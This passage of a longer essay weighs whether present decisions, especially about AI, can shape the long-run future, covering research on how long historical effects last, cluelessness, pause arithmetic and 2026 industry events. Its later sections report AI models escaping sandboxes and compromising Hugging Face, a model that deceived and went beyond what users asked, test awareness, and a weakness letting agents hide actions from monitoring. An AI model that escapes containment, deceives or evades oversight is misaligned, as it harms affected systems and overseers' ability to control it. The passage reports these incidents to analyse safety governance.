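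Nunn and Wantchekon combined a 2005 survey of African households with estimates of how many people the slave traders took from each ethnic group. Members of the hardest-hit groups reported less trust in their relatives, neighbours, local government and other members of their own group.

The groups that sold more slaves might have been less trusting to begin with. To test this, Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast, which affected how many people traders took but, they argue, did not affect trust in any other way. Groups from further inland, which lost fewer people, are more trusting today. In Asia and Europe, where there was no comparable trade, they found no significant link between trust and distance from the coast. They also calculated that unmeasured differences between groups would need to matter three to eleven times as much as the measured ones to explain away the result.

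Finally, they looked at people who no longer live where their ancestors did. People who move keep their beliefs but leave behind the courts and local government of their ancestral home. The history of a person's own ethnic group mattered at least twice as much as the history of the place where the person lives. This suggests that families have passed the mistrust down, and that bad local institutions explain only part of it.

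Nunn and Wantchekon offer two explanations for why the effect has lasted. Mistrust may sustain itself, since people who do not trust one another may support weaker institutions, which then give them good reason for mistrust. Or the effect may still be slowly fading. They cite a study of Germany, where 45 years of division left easterners more favourable to state intervention than westerners. The study predicted that this difference would disappear within 20 to 40 years of reunification, which looks much more like a fading effect than a permanent one.

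### Whether the statistics hold up

The study of mistrust is one of many that find traces of the distant past in present-day surveys and incomes. Kelly (2019) argued in *The standard errors of persistence* that many of these findings could be products of geography. In most of the 27 studies he examined, random numbers arranged in realistic spatial patterns often explained the present better than the historical variable did.

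This can happen because neighbouring places resemble each other. Suppose a researcher compares 250 towns that fall into a few clusters, and the towns within each cluster are nearly identical. She has only a handful of independent observations, but her software treats every town as one. Any two things that vary from north to south will also seem related, even if neither affects the other.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, showed that spatial patterns can make unrelated variables appear linked. They placed 250 imaginary towns on a map, gave them two unrelated variables with realistic spatial patterns, and tested for a link. A standard test should report a false link about 5 per cent of the time. Without a correction for geography, it did so 38 per cent of the time.

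Conley and Kelly then retested 30 leading studies with a method that accounts for regional trends and for the similarity of neighbouring places. Only two results remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and another two at 10 per cent. In some cases, much simpler corrections were enough to make a result insignificant. One well-known study linked the modern wealth of nations to their technology in 1000 BC. If there were no real link, a result as strong as the original would arise by chance about 0.2 per cent of the time. After they allowed for distance from the equator and for differences between world regions, the figure was 83 per cent.

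Nunn and Wantchekon's study did comparatively well in these simpler tests. When Conley and Kelly replaced its figures for slave exports with artificial ones that had a similar spatial pattern, only about 3 in 1,000 artificial sets produced a link with trust as strong as the real one. They also found that the study's margins of error were somewhat too narrow. A later working paper by Berggreen-Clausen and Gokmen found that the effect comes mostly from areas suited to the tsetse fly, which spreads disease, so local conditions may determine whether such a legacy survives.

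Conley and Kelly stress that they have not disproved any individual study. The past may have had large effects that the data are too poor to reveal. Their work removes much of the evidence that historical events commonly have measurable effects many centuries later, but it is not evidence that such effects fade.

### From centuries to millions of years

Some customs have lasted more than a thousand years, and historians can trace them without regression analysis. Islam has forbidden alcohol for about 1,400 years. The geneticist David Reich reports in *Who We Are and How We Got Here* (2018) that some groups within India's caste system have married almost entirely among themselves for thousands of years. Neither custom looks like one that every society would have adopted anyway.

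Such cases refute the claim that everything washes out within a few generations, but they are much less informative about a million years. Suppose a custom has lasted 1,400 years. If customs of its kind end at a rate (Tarsney's r) of 1 in 5,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is 76 per cent. If the rate is 1 in 5 million, it is 99.97 per cent. The custom's survival is almost as likely at either rate, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. Over a million years, however, the custom's chance of surviving is 82 per cent at the slower rate and about 1 in 10^87 at the faster one.

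A large collection of customs would help more than a single custom, provided it included those that died out. At the faster rate, about a quarter of them would disappear within 1,400 years, and at the slower rate almost none would. But people remember the religions that survived much better than the sects that didn't, and customs within one religion tend to survive or disappear together. Even a perfect record of the past five thousand years would not be enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10 million from a rate of 1 in 10 billion.

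The conditions that let customs survive also change. The AI-run institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe might last far longer than any custom has so far, while a society in which AI produced a century's worth of new ideas every year might abandon its customs far sooner than past societies did. The survival or collapse of past customs and institutions is therefore weak evidence, either way, about whether the effects of decisions about AI will last.

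## Can anyone tell which actions would help?

Even if some effects of present action last, knowing this doesn't help people decide what to do if they cannot tell which actions would help. They are like the player who turns the coin over without looking. Philosophers call this condition cluelessness, which means having no good grounds for judging whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

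### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Almost any action has large effects that nobody can foresee. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. Even such a short delay will probably change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child and its descendants do results partly from the decision to stop.

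Greaves rejects the hope of some philosophers that such effects die away or that the good ones cancel the bad. The number of people who owe their existence to the decision grows with each generation, and random effects rarely add up to zero. If each of n independent effects is equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse, the typical size of the total grows in proportion to √n. After 10,000 effects, it is around 100 units in one direction or the other. So nobody can know whether helping the woman will actually turn out better than walking past.

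But the unforeseen effects do cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. The passer-by should give the two stories equal probability, so they give her no reason to prefer either choice, and she can decide by the effects she can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

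Greaves's reasoning relies on the principle that possibilities should get equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. Careless use of the principle leads to contradictions. For example, someone who knows nothing about a book's colour could give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because there are ten possible colours. Greaves thinks this shows only that the principle needs limits, since medical statistics needs some version of it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

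Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to expect an action's unforeseen effects to be systematically better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children, who later have children of their own, and lower child mortality also changes how many children parents choose to have. The effect on population could matter more than the benefit to the children saved, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not mirror images, so nobody can assume that they are equally strong.

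### The case of a pause

It is also hard to tell whether pausing AI development would help. A pause could give researchers time to learn how to align more capable systems, or it could let less careful developers who ignore it take the lead.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill gives reasons why an attempt to slow AI down could fail and why it could succeed. The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to race ahead while the other holds back, and software improvements would be hard to police. But an economy that doubled in size every six months would threaten whoever was in power, so leaders in both countries may prefer a slower pace. Each country would also probably find out quickly if the other cheated, which would make cooperation easier to sustain.

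Suppose a pause that rivals join would raise the chance of a good long-run outcome by 10 percentage points, and a pause they ignore would lower it by 5. If q is the probability that they join, the expected change in percentage points is

10q − 5(1 − q) = 15q − 5

The pause helps if q is above one in three. It gains 4 points if q is 60 per cent and loses 2 if q is 20 per cent. If the evidence is compatible with any value in that range, it does not show whether to pause.

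One response is to settle on a single probability anyway. Someone who chose 40 per cent would expect the pause to gain 1 point and would therefore support it. Greaves allows that this may be right, but also explores the view that people should keep the whole range of probabilities in mind. They could then call one action better only if it had the higher expected value at every probability in the range. By that standard, neither pausing nor carrying on is better than the other, so cluelessness is not a reason to carry on.

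### Starting a nuclear war for safety's sake

Schwitzgebel thinks that over a billion years people are clueless about almost everything, and he argues for this with a deliberately outrageous example. Longtermists want humanity to take threats to its existence seriously, and they generally think a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. So perhaps they should start one. Suppose the war has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity, but otherwise frightens the survivors into being more careful. For the next 10,000 years, the risk of extinction is then 1.9 per cent per century instead of 2 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving those hundred centuries is

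without the war: 0.98^100 = 13.3%

with the war: 0.95 × 0.981^100 = 14.0%

He adds that it might be best to have the war soon, before weapons become more powerful.

He also argues that humans should voluntarily go extinct for the sake of dolphins. If humans are almost certain to destroy themselves within 10,000 years and ruin the planet for other species in the process, dolphins and their descendants might fare better over the next billion years were humans to peacefully stop reproducing now.

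Schwitzgebel recommends neither course. He wants to show how easily anyone can invent a story about the distant future and attach numbers to it. He thinks people have no good way to judge such stories and believe the ones that appeal to them. He denies that they have grounds for thinking a good long-run outcome even slightly more or less likely than a bad one. Even a slight difference could matter. If a war had a 50.1 per cent chance of making the next billion years worse and a 49.9 per cent chance of making them better, the stakes would be so large that this difference could decide the matter. One of his suggestions is to treat a benefit of any given size as exactly as likely as a harm of the same size.

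People are not quite as helpless as this, because they can look for the weak points in a story. With Schwitzgebel's numbers, for example, the survivors' caution would have to last about 5,000 years, roughly the length of recorded history, to make up for the danger of the war itself. If it wore off after 1,000 years, the war would reduce the chance of surviving 10,000 years from 13.3 to 12.7 per cent. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects a catastrophe to leave people less cooperative and less trusting, which would make later dangers harder to manage.

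These are good reasons to reject the argument for war, but they depend on some knowledge of how people behave over centuries. Nobody has similar knowledge about which species would make the best use of the Earth over a billion years. Schwitzgebel accepts that a nuclear war would plausibly be bad over a thousand years. He thinks foresight fails somewhere between a thousand and a billion years, but does not say where.

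He also argues that if the universe lasts for ever, as he thinks current physics suggests, almost every action will have infinitely many good and bad effects. The total value of giving a million dollars to charity is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, and so is the total value of using the money to burn down a neighbour's house. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of such a universe makes both expected values undefined.

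One answer is to ignore everything after the heat death of the universe, because effects that remote are pure chance. Schwitzgebel calls this reasonable, but points out that if ignorance justifies a cut-off there, it might justify a much earlier one. The argument is a serious problem for decision theory, but it applies to every action, from charity to arson, so it gives no special reason to doubt that people can influence AI.

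### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The calculation about a pause is at least based on known ways a pause could help or harm. A newer objection is that whether an action helps or harms may depend on possibilities nobody has thought of, a problem philosophers call unawareness.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) illustrates the difficulty of knowing which actions would help with imaginary longtermists in the Middle Ages. They would not have foreseen the scientific and industrial revolutions, so they could not have seen the value of hastening them. They might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. People trying to steer AI could be making a similar mistake.

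Greaves and MacAskill give three replies. Failing to think of a possibility, like lacking any other information, can lead to a worse decision without making that decision unreasonable at the time. A person can also add a catch-all possibility to the calculation, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". Finally, the familiar options are worth just as much even if there are better ones that nobody has noticed.

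The last reply deals with missing options, but missing consequences are the harder problem. The catch-all is meant to cover them, but somebody has to estimate its value under each action. Suppose the known effects of a policy add up to +1, and the effects nobody has thought of could plausibly average anything from −5 to +5. The total then lies between −4 and +6. Setting the unknown part to zero would give a total of +1, but it would treat complex cluelessness as if it were simple. Attempts to manage complicated systems have often done unforeseen harm, which is a reason not to intervene, but people may also notice the dangers of acting more readily than those of doing nothing, which favors intervening.

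Greaves and MacAskill also answer the charge that the probabilities in such calculations are arbitrary. They describe the sort of assumptions that would make spending on AI safety worse than buying bed nets. For example, there would be only 10^14 future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 0.001 per cent, and a billion dollars would reduce that chance by only 0.001 per cent of its size. The money would then save

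10^14 × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives

or 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bed nets. They consider such pessimistic assumptions unreasonable.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the benefit is real but tiny. But the calculation assumes that the spending reduces the risk, and a clueless person is unsure whether the spending might increase it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. Their reply is plausible for research into detecting deceptive AI, but less obviously right for funding a company or campaigning for a law.

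Anthony DiGiovanni argues that unawareness leaves people with no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, named for a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, held a contest for the best critique of this argument. The contest attracted 76 essays, but none significantly changed the judges' minds, and they did not award the top prize of up to $50,000 (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is only modest evidence that the argument is sound.

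Elliott Thornley won first place for showing that people can sometimes rule out an action even if they cannot say which is best. Suppose governments could adopt a half-measure instead of a full pause. The table shows by how many percentage points each option might change the chance of a good outcome.

| Chance that rivals join | Carry on | Half-measure | Full pause | Lottery: 40% full pause, 60% carry on |
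|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.8 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | +1 | +0.4 |
| 60% | 0 | +1 | +4 | +1.6 |

The lottery beats the half-measure in every row, so governments should reject the half-measure, although they still do not know whether to pause. Jesse Clifton, another judge, admired the argument but thought that being the best option on one set of probabilities is very weak support. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one reading of the evidence but terrible on another, under which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause.

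Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with degrees of support. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The full pause ranges from −2 to +4, so its midpoint is 1 and its half-width is 3. Carrying on is always 0, so the pause scores one-third, or mild support. Clifton objected that the edges of such ranges are too vague for the method to be useful. In this example, if the lowest plausible chance that rivals join were 5 per cent instead of 20, the score would fall slightly below zero, a result in favour of carrying on.

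West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unawareness as a shortage of time to work out what known facts imply. He argues that people can estimate and set limits on how much they are missing. His approach suits overlooked consequences of familiar facts better than undiscovered facts, since a medieval scholar, for example, could not have predicted the steam engine by thinking longer.

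### How many decisions depend on the far future

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that expected benefits to the far future outweigh all nearer effects in many fewer decisions than longtermists suppose. For most actions, the probability of a lasting effect falls quickly as the size of the effect increases. The possible good and bad effects also largely cancel out, because the evidence about the distant future is too weak to favour either strongly. And people choose from the few options they know about, which are unlikely to include the rare actions that would do enormous lasting good.

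Thorstad notes that researchers have seldom checked forecasts made even 20 or 30 years ahead, and that the results are mixed. Few experts are willing to forecast centuries ahead. The Roman sacking of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, but even in hindsight it is hard to say whether the change was for the better.

He thinks the search for dangerous asteroids may be an exception. The US Congress funded the Space Guard Survey, which since the 1990s has mapped about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. Astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction and know roughly how often such asteroids hit the Earth. They also had a workable way to find them. If the survey prevented extinction, the effect could last a very long time.

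Work on AI risk has few of these advantages. The industry is so large and well funded that even rich donors may struggle to change its direction. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make AI development safer. Many of them now doubt the company's commitment to safety, and longtermists lost their places on its board after a dispute in late 2023. Their money may have helped build the kind of system they feared. Thorstad also suggests that longtermist lobbying for limits on US chip exports to China may have worsened relations between the two countries. If so, the lobbying also made it harder for them to agree on a pause.

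Thorstad claims only to have put the burden of proof on supporters of reducing such risks, not to have refuted their case. His conclusion is compatible with an open future, because a great deal could depend on the decisions with foreseeable effects on the far future, even if these are only one in a thousand. For the other 999, he thinks people can decide by the near-term effects if the expected long-run effects are close to zero. Under complex cluelessness they cannot be so sure of this, because the long-run effects might be large in either direction.

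### Keeping options open

People who don't know what to aim for could try to avoid permanent decisions until they know more. Many of the proposals in the Forethought essay have this purpose, though MacAskill warns that some of his ideas may be misguided or even harmful.

Waiting requires forecasts of its own. Suppose the people choosing a permanent policy today have a probability p₀ of choosing well, and people deciding later would have a higher probability p₁. But there is also a chance c that someone imposes a bad policy in the meantime. Waiting is better if

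(1 − c) × p₁ > p₀

If p₀ is 55 per cent and p₁ is 75 per cent, waiting is better only if c is below about 27 per cent. The case for delay therefore depends on how much people will learn and who might act first.

Temporary agreements need the least foresight. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, an international project to build the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were not final. Members began negotiating permanent terms after five years and brought them into force four years later. MacAskill suggests similar arrangements for the rights of AI systems and for any international project to build AGI. If AI sped events up greatly, a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set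 number of years.

An expiry date lets people correct a mistake without having to predict what the mistake will be. But it works only if whoever holds power at the time is willing to reconsider, and it ends good safeguards as well as bad ones.

Delaying the settlement of space is harder. MacAskill suggests rules that would take effect only once the space economy reached, say, 1 per cent of the Earth's, so nobody would need to predict when that would happen. But as with a pause, a country that obeyed the rules could lose out to one that did not.

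Preventing dictatorship is a more promising aim, since people with very different values have reason to want it. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, and developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Their effects over the next few decades matter most, and these are easier to judge than effects over a million years.

Other proposals could defeat their own purpose. MacAskill suggests that a country or coalition with a large lead in AI would have room to slow down at the most dangerous moments, but he warns that such a leader might become an autocracy. Giving AI systems rights could protect vast numbers of minds, but doing so too early could make it harder for people to keep control. There are serious reasons for and against each proposal, so recommending one requires the kind of judgment that complex cluelessness calls into question.

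### Better judgment and nearer milestones

People could also reduce their ignorance. MacAskill wants developers to build AI tools for checking facts, making forecasts and advising politicians. An independent agency could rate AI models by whether they help users form accurate beliefs. Donors could also pay for AI models to research the long-run effects of major decisions, as soon as the models are good enough. He suspects people will rely on such advice too little rather than too much.

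These proposals address unawareness directly, because better reasoners may notice possibilities that others have missed. They still depend on people mostly using their improved judgment for good ends. The same tools could help a dictator plan, and AI that explains things well may also be very good at manipulation. The proposals also won't help someone who doubts even that wiser people would make the future better. But that doubt would also count against thinking carefully before any decision that affects the long run, and few people would accept that conclusion.

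MacAskill also suggests giving more power to responsible people, which requires knowing who they are. The donors who backed OpenAI thought they had identified such people. He warns that people may wrongly conclude that they themselves are the most responsible, and he generally prefers measures that spread power. But he also notes that a single decision-maker might do better in expectation than many separate ones if the value of the future depends on getting several things right at once.

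It is more practical to judge actions by their effects on nearer milestones. If AI is likely to make one of a few outcomes permanent within decades, people need to judge which of those outcomes is better and which actions make it more likely in that time. They don't have to predict the next billion years in detail, and they can check some of their predictions along the way. A medieval scholar could have seen whether a new farming method improved the next harvest, even though he could not have foreseen what it would lead to after a thousand years.

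Milestones can also make a decision less dependent on a forecast. Suppose governments agree to end the AI pause after six months unless their rivals have verifiably joined. This might reduce the loss from a failed pause from 5 percentage points to 1. The expected change would then be

10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

which is positive whenever q is above about 9 per cent. The pause would now be the better choice across the whole range from 20 to 60 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about q. The governments would still have to detect cheating and restart development before they lost their lead, but they could check their ability to do so in advance. A short pause also limits how long any harm nobody had thought of could build up before they reconsidered.

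## Have decisions changed the course of AI so far?

Companies and governments have made decisions about AI for years, and some of the results are now visible. A decision can change when a system arrives, who develops it, what kind of system it is, or on what terms people may use it. The decision's importance also depends on whether the same change would soon have happened anyway, how long it lasted, and whether it affects the long-run outcome.

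A simple rule gives the delay that one developer's restraint can cause. Suppose a company postpones a model by a time d, and the nearest developer that does not hold back would release an equally capable model a time g after the original date. Then

delay for the world = the smaller of d and g

If a company waits a year and its rival is two months behind, the public waits two months. This assumes that the rival carries on as before, but it might slow down too, or hurry to take advantage of the opening.

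### The transformer, OpenAI and ChatGPT

Drago cites the modern AI industry as proof that people can steer technology. Google published the design of the transformer in 2017, OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. He thinks these choices brought general intelligence decades closer, but he does not discuss how close anyone else was to doing the same.

The transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. Most earlier language networks processed a sentence one word at a time, which made them slow to train. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a Google paper by Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, described a network that compares all the words with one another at once, so many processors can share the work. This method, called attention, dated from 2014. A month before the Google paper, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook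 published a different translation network that could also train on all the words of a sentence at once. It beat Google's translation system from the previous year and ran about ten times as fast.

Somebody would probably have replaced the older networks soon, though perhaps with something worse than transformers. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the older networks predicted the first words of a passage about as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

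Google published the transformer design, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. Google could instead have used the design without publishing it. Secrecy would have delayed GPT, perhaps by a few years, but a delay of decades is implausible because all eight inventors had left Google by 2023 and several of them had started AI companies.

OpenAI's founding mainly changed who led the field. Its backers promised a billion dollars in December 2015, but OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In 2019, after little more than three years of depending on donations, it created a for-profit arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. In 2020 it announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as a model Microsoft had announced three months earlier. Huawei and the Korean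 company Naver announced models of about 200 billion parameters in the spring of 2021.

That suggests a lead of about a year. But Huawei and Naver had seen OpenAI's results, and nobody knows how long they would otherwise have waited before spending so much on an untested idea. OpenAI's place in the industry has lasted much longer than its technical lead. It is still one of the leading developers eleven years after its founding, and its former employees founded another, Anthropic, in 2021.

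ChatGPT's rivals were much closer behind. Google had announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021 but kept it from the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two engineers had left Google after executives declined to release a chatbot they had built. Their new company, Character.AI, released its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in summer 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of March 2023, the public could use chatbots from both Google and Anthropic.

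Two companies had therefore chosen to wait, and their choice had an effect until a rival released a product. The wait ended within four months of that release, much as Dafoe's theory of competition predicts. If OpenAI had also waited, Character.AI or another start-up would probably have shown within a year or two how much people wanted such a product.

ChatGPT also started an investment boom. As Drago notes, most people at OpenAI did not expect the product to succeed, so they can hardly have intended the boom. He supports his claim about decades by pointing out that experts' forecasts of the time until AGI have shrunk about tenfold since 2020. That is weak evidence of what the three decisions caused, because forecasters would also have shortened their estimates if they had learned that the problem was easier than they thought.

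### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026 OpenAI slowed down several times and said so publicly. That July, its models escaped from a sandbox (a closed environment for testing software) and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The table lists what OpenAI did next.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August | Slowed the release of its Astra model and announced a two-week pause in some training | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September |
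| 20 September | Paused training of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that it did. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model to the public that month, with stronger safeguards, within eight weeks of the August warning.

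OpenAI changed its procedures more than its timetable. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while researchers studied smaller ones. OpenAI introduced automated detectors that inspected a model's internal activity at every step and passed anything suspicious to more powerful investigating systems. It wanted alerts to reach staff within 30 minutes, and expected staff to pause the run if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covered, and wrote that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

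Part of the monitoring relies on a model's written reasoning, which can be misleading. When Fortune (2026) asked Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, about this problem, he said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

The new controls did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training eleven days after stopping, this time without internet access. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that attackers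 could have used to run their own code on other people's systems.

Outsiders cannot yet say how well the improvements work. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but Reuters says the groups had not verified this.

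GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people asked without checking with them. The decision probably changed both which system the public received and when. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than the last released version, though it also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. But it came out only about six weeks after the shelved model was due, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched three other models that same September.

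### Why one company's pause is short

Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards were enough and that it did not need to pause. All the leading companies signed a letter on "pacing" the frontier, but Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. By late September, Sam Altman and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). But no leading developer had promised to wait for the others.

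Competition can also encourage restraint. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. When companies compete for scarce researchers, many of whom worry about safety, a company can lose them by moving too fast. A company preparing to sell shares also has reason to avoid breaking into other people's computers.

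Freedman thought the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models are aligned. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more encouraged. She thought the aim was for companies to take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than to delay for a fixed period. If she is right, the time needed might range from eleven days to more than eleven months, depending on the problem. But a company that decides for itself when it has done enough can also lower the standard.

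OpenAI has since made its procedures stricter. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case, which airlines and nuclear plants also use, is an evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These rules bind OpenAI's employees, but its managers can change them. In August they were already rewriting the company's main safety framework, most of which dated from 2023.

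### What governments ordered and what they requested

The US government can move faster than a company committee. In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards.

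*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), in the magazine Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the reversal shows how hard it is to restrict one company while others offer similar capabilities. That difficulty probably explains part of the reversal, but the regulator may also have got what it wanted, since it withdrew the order after the company agreed to new safeguards. The order kept two models from the public for 19 days and changed the terms on which they returned.

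A company that defies export controls risks fines and prosecution. But they were an odd tool for the purpose. The legal journal Just Security, introducing an interview with former State Department legal adviser Brian Egan, called their use against Anthropic's models "unprecedented". Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, collected reactions the next day, including a plea for more stable regulation.

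No such system exists yet. Earlier in June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the government has not published the framework and outsiders do not know which models it covers. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company may regard a request as voluntary in name only. Still, officials who can make these requests in private can also stop making them without outsiders knowing.

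The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is voluntary too. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Missing these dates would not be illegal, though breaking a promise to the president could hurt a company.

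Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The two governments had also announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September, but none of this obliges either country to slow down.

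The talks could still matter more than anything the Commerce Department did in June. In the rule for delays, g is the lead over the nearest developer that does not take part. If one American company holds back, that developer is probably another American company a few weeks or months behind, and if they all do, it is probably a Chinese company. An agreement that both governments could enforce would cover the nearest rivals in both countries and allow a much longer delay.

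### Copying, prices and spending

Determinists have good evidence that the gap between developers is small. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, compared models' scores on standard tests in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

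On those figures, even a complete halt by the companies that sell closed models might delay a given capability by only about three months, though the true delay is probably longer. A halt would also slow the developers of open-weight models, who learn from the leading companies' products and in some cases train directly on their outputs. The leading companies also have stronger, unreleased models. And the gap is wider for some dangerous abilities, such as cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind.

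A six-month lead can help if people use it well. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes given new models to selected partners first. Defenders can then find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have an equally strong tool. The capability becomes public on nearly the same date as it otherwise would, but it does less damage.

The price of AI is falling even faster than rivals are catching up. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Some falls are much faster than this average. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold fall. A university department may be able to afford in two years what only a few rich companies can afford this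 year, and a government that wants to control the activity will then have many more people to watch.

An eleven-day pause looks tiny compared with this trend. If it had stopped all progress everywhere, prices by its end would have been about 8 per cent higher than without it. OpenAI paused only the training of its own largest models, so the effect on prices was almost certainly smaller.

By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Companies that have promised to pay for data centres for decades will want to use them, and will lobby against rules that would leave them idle.

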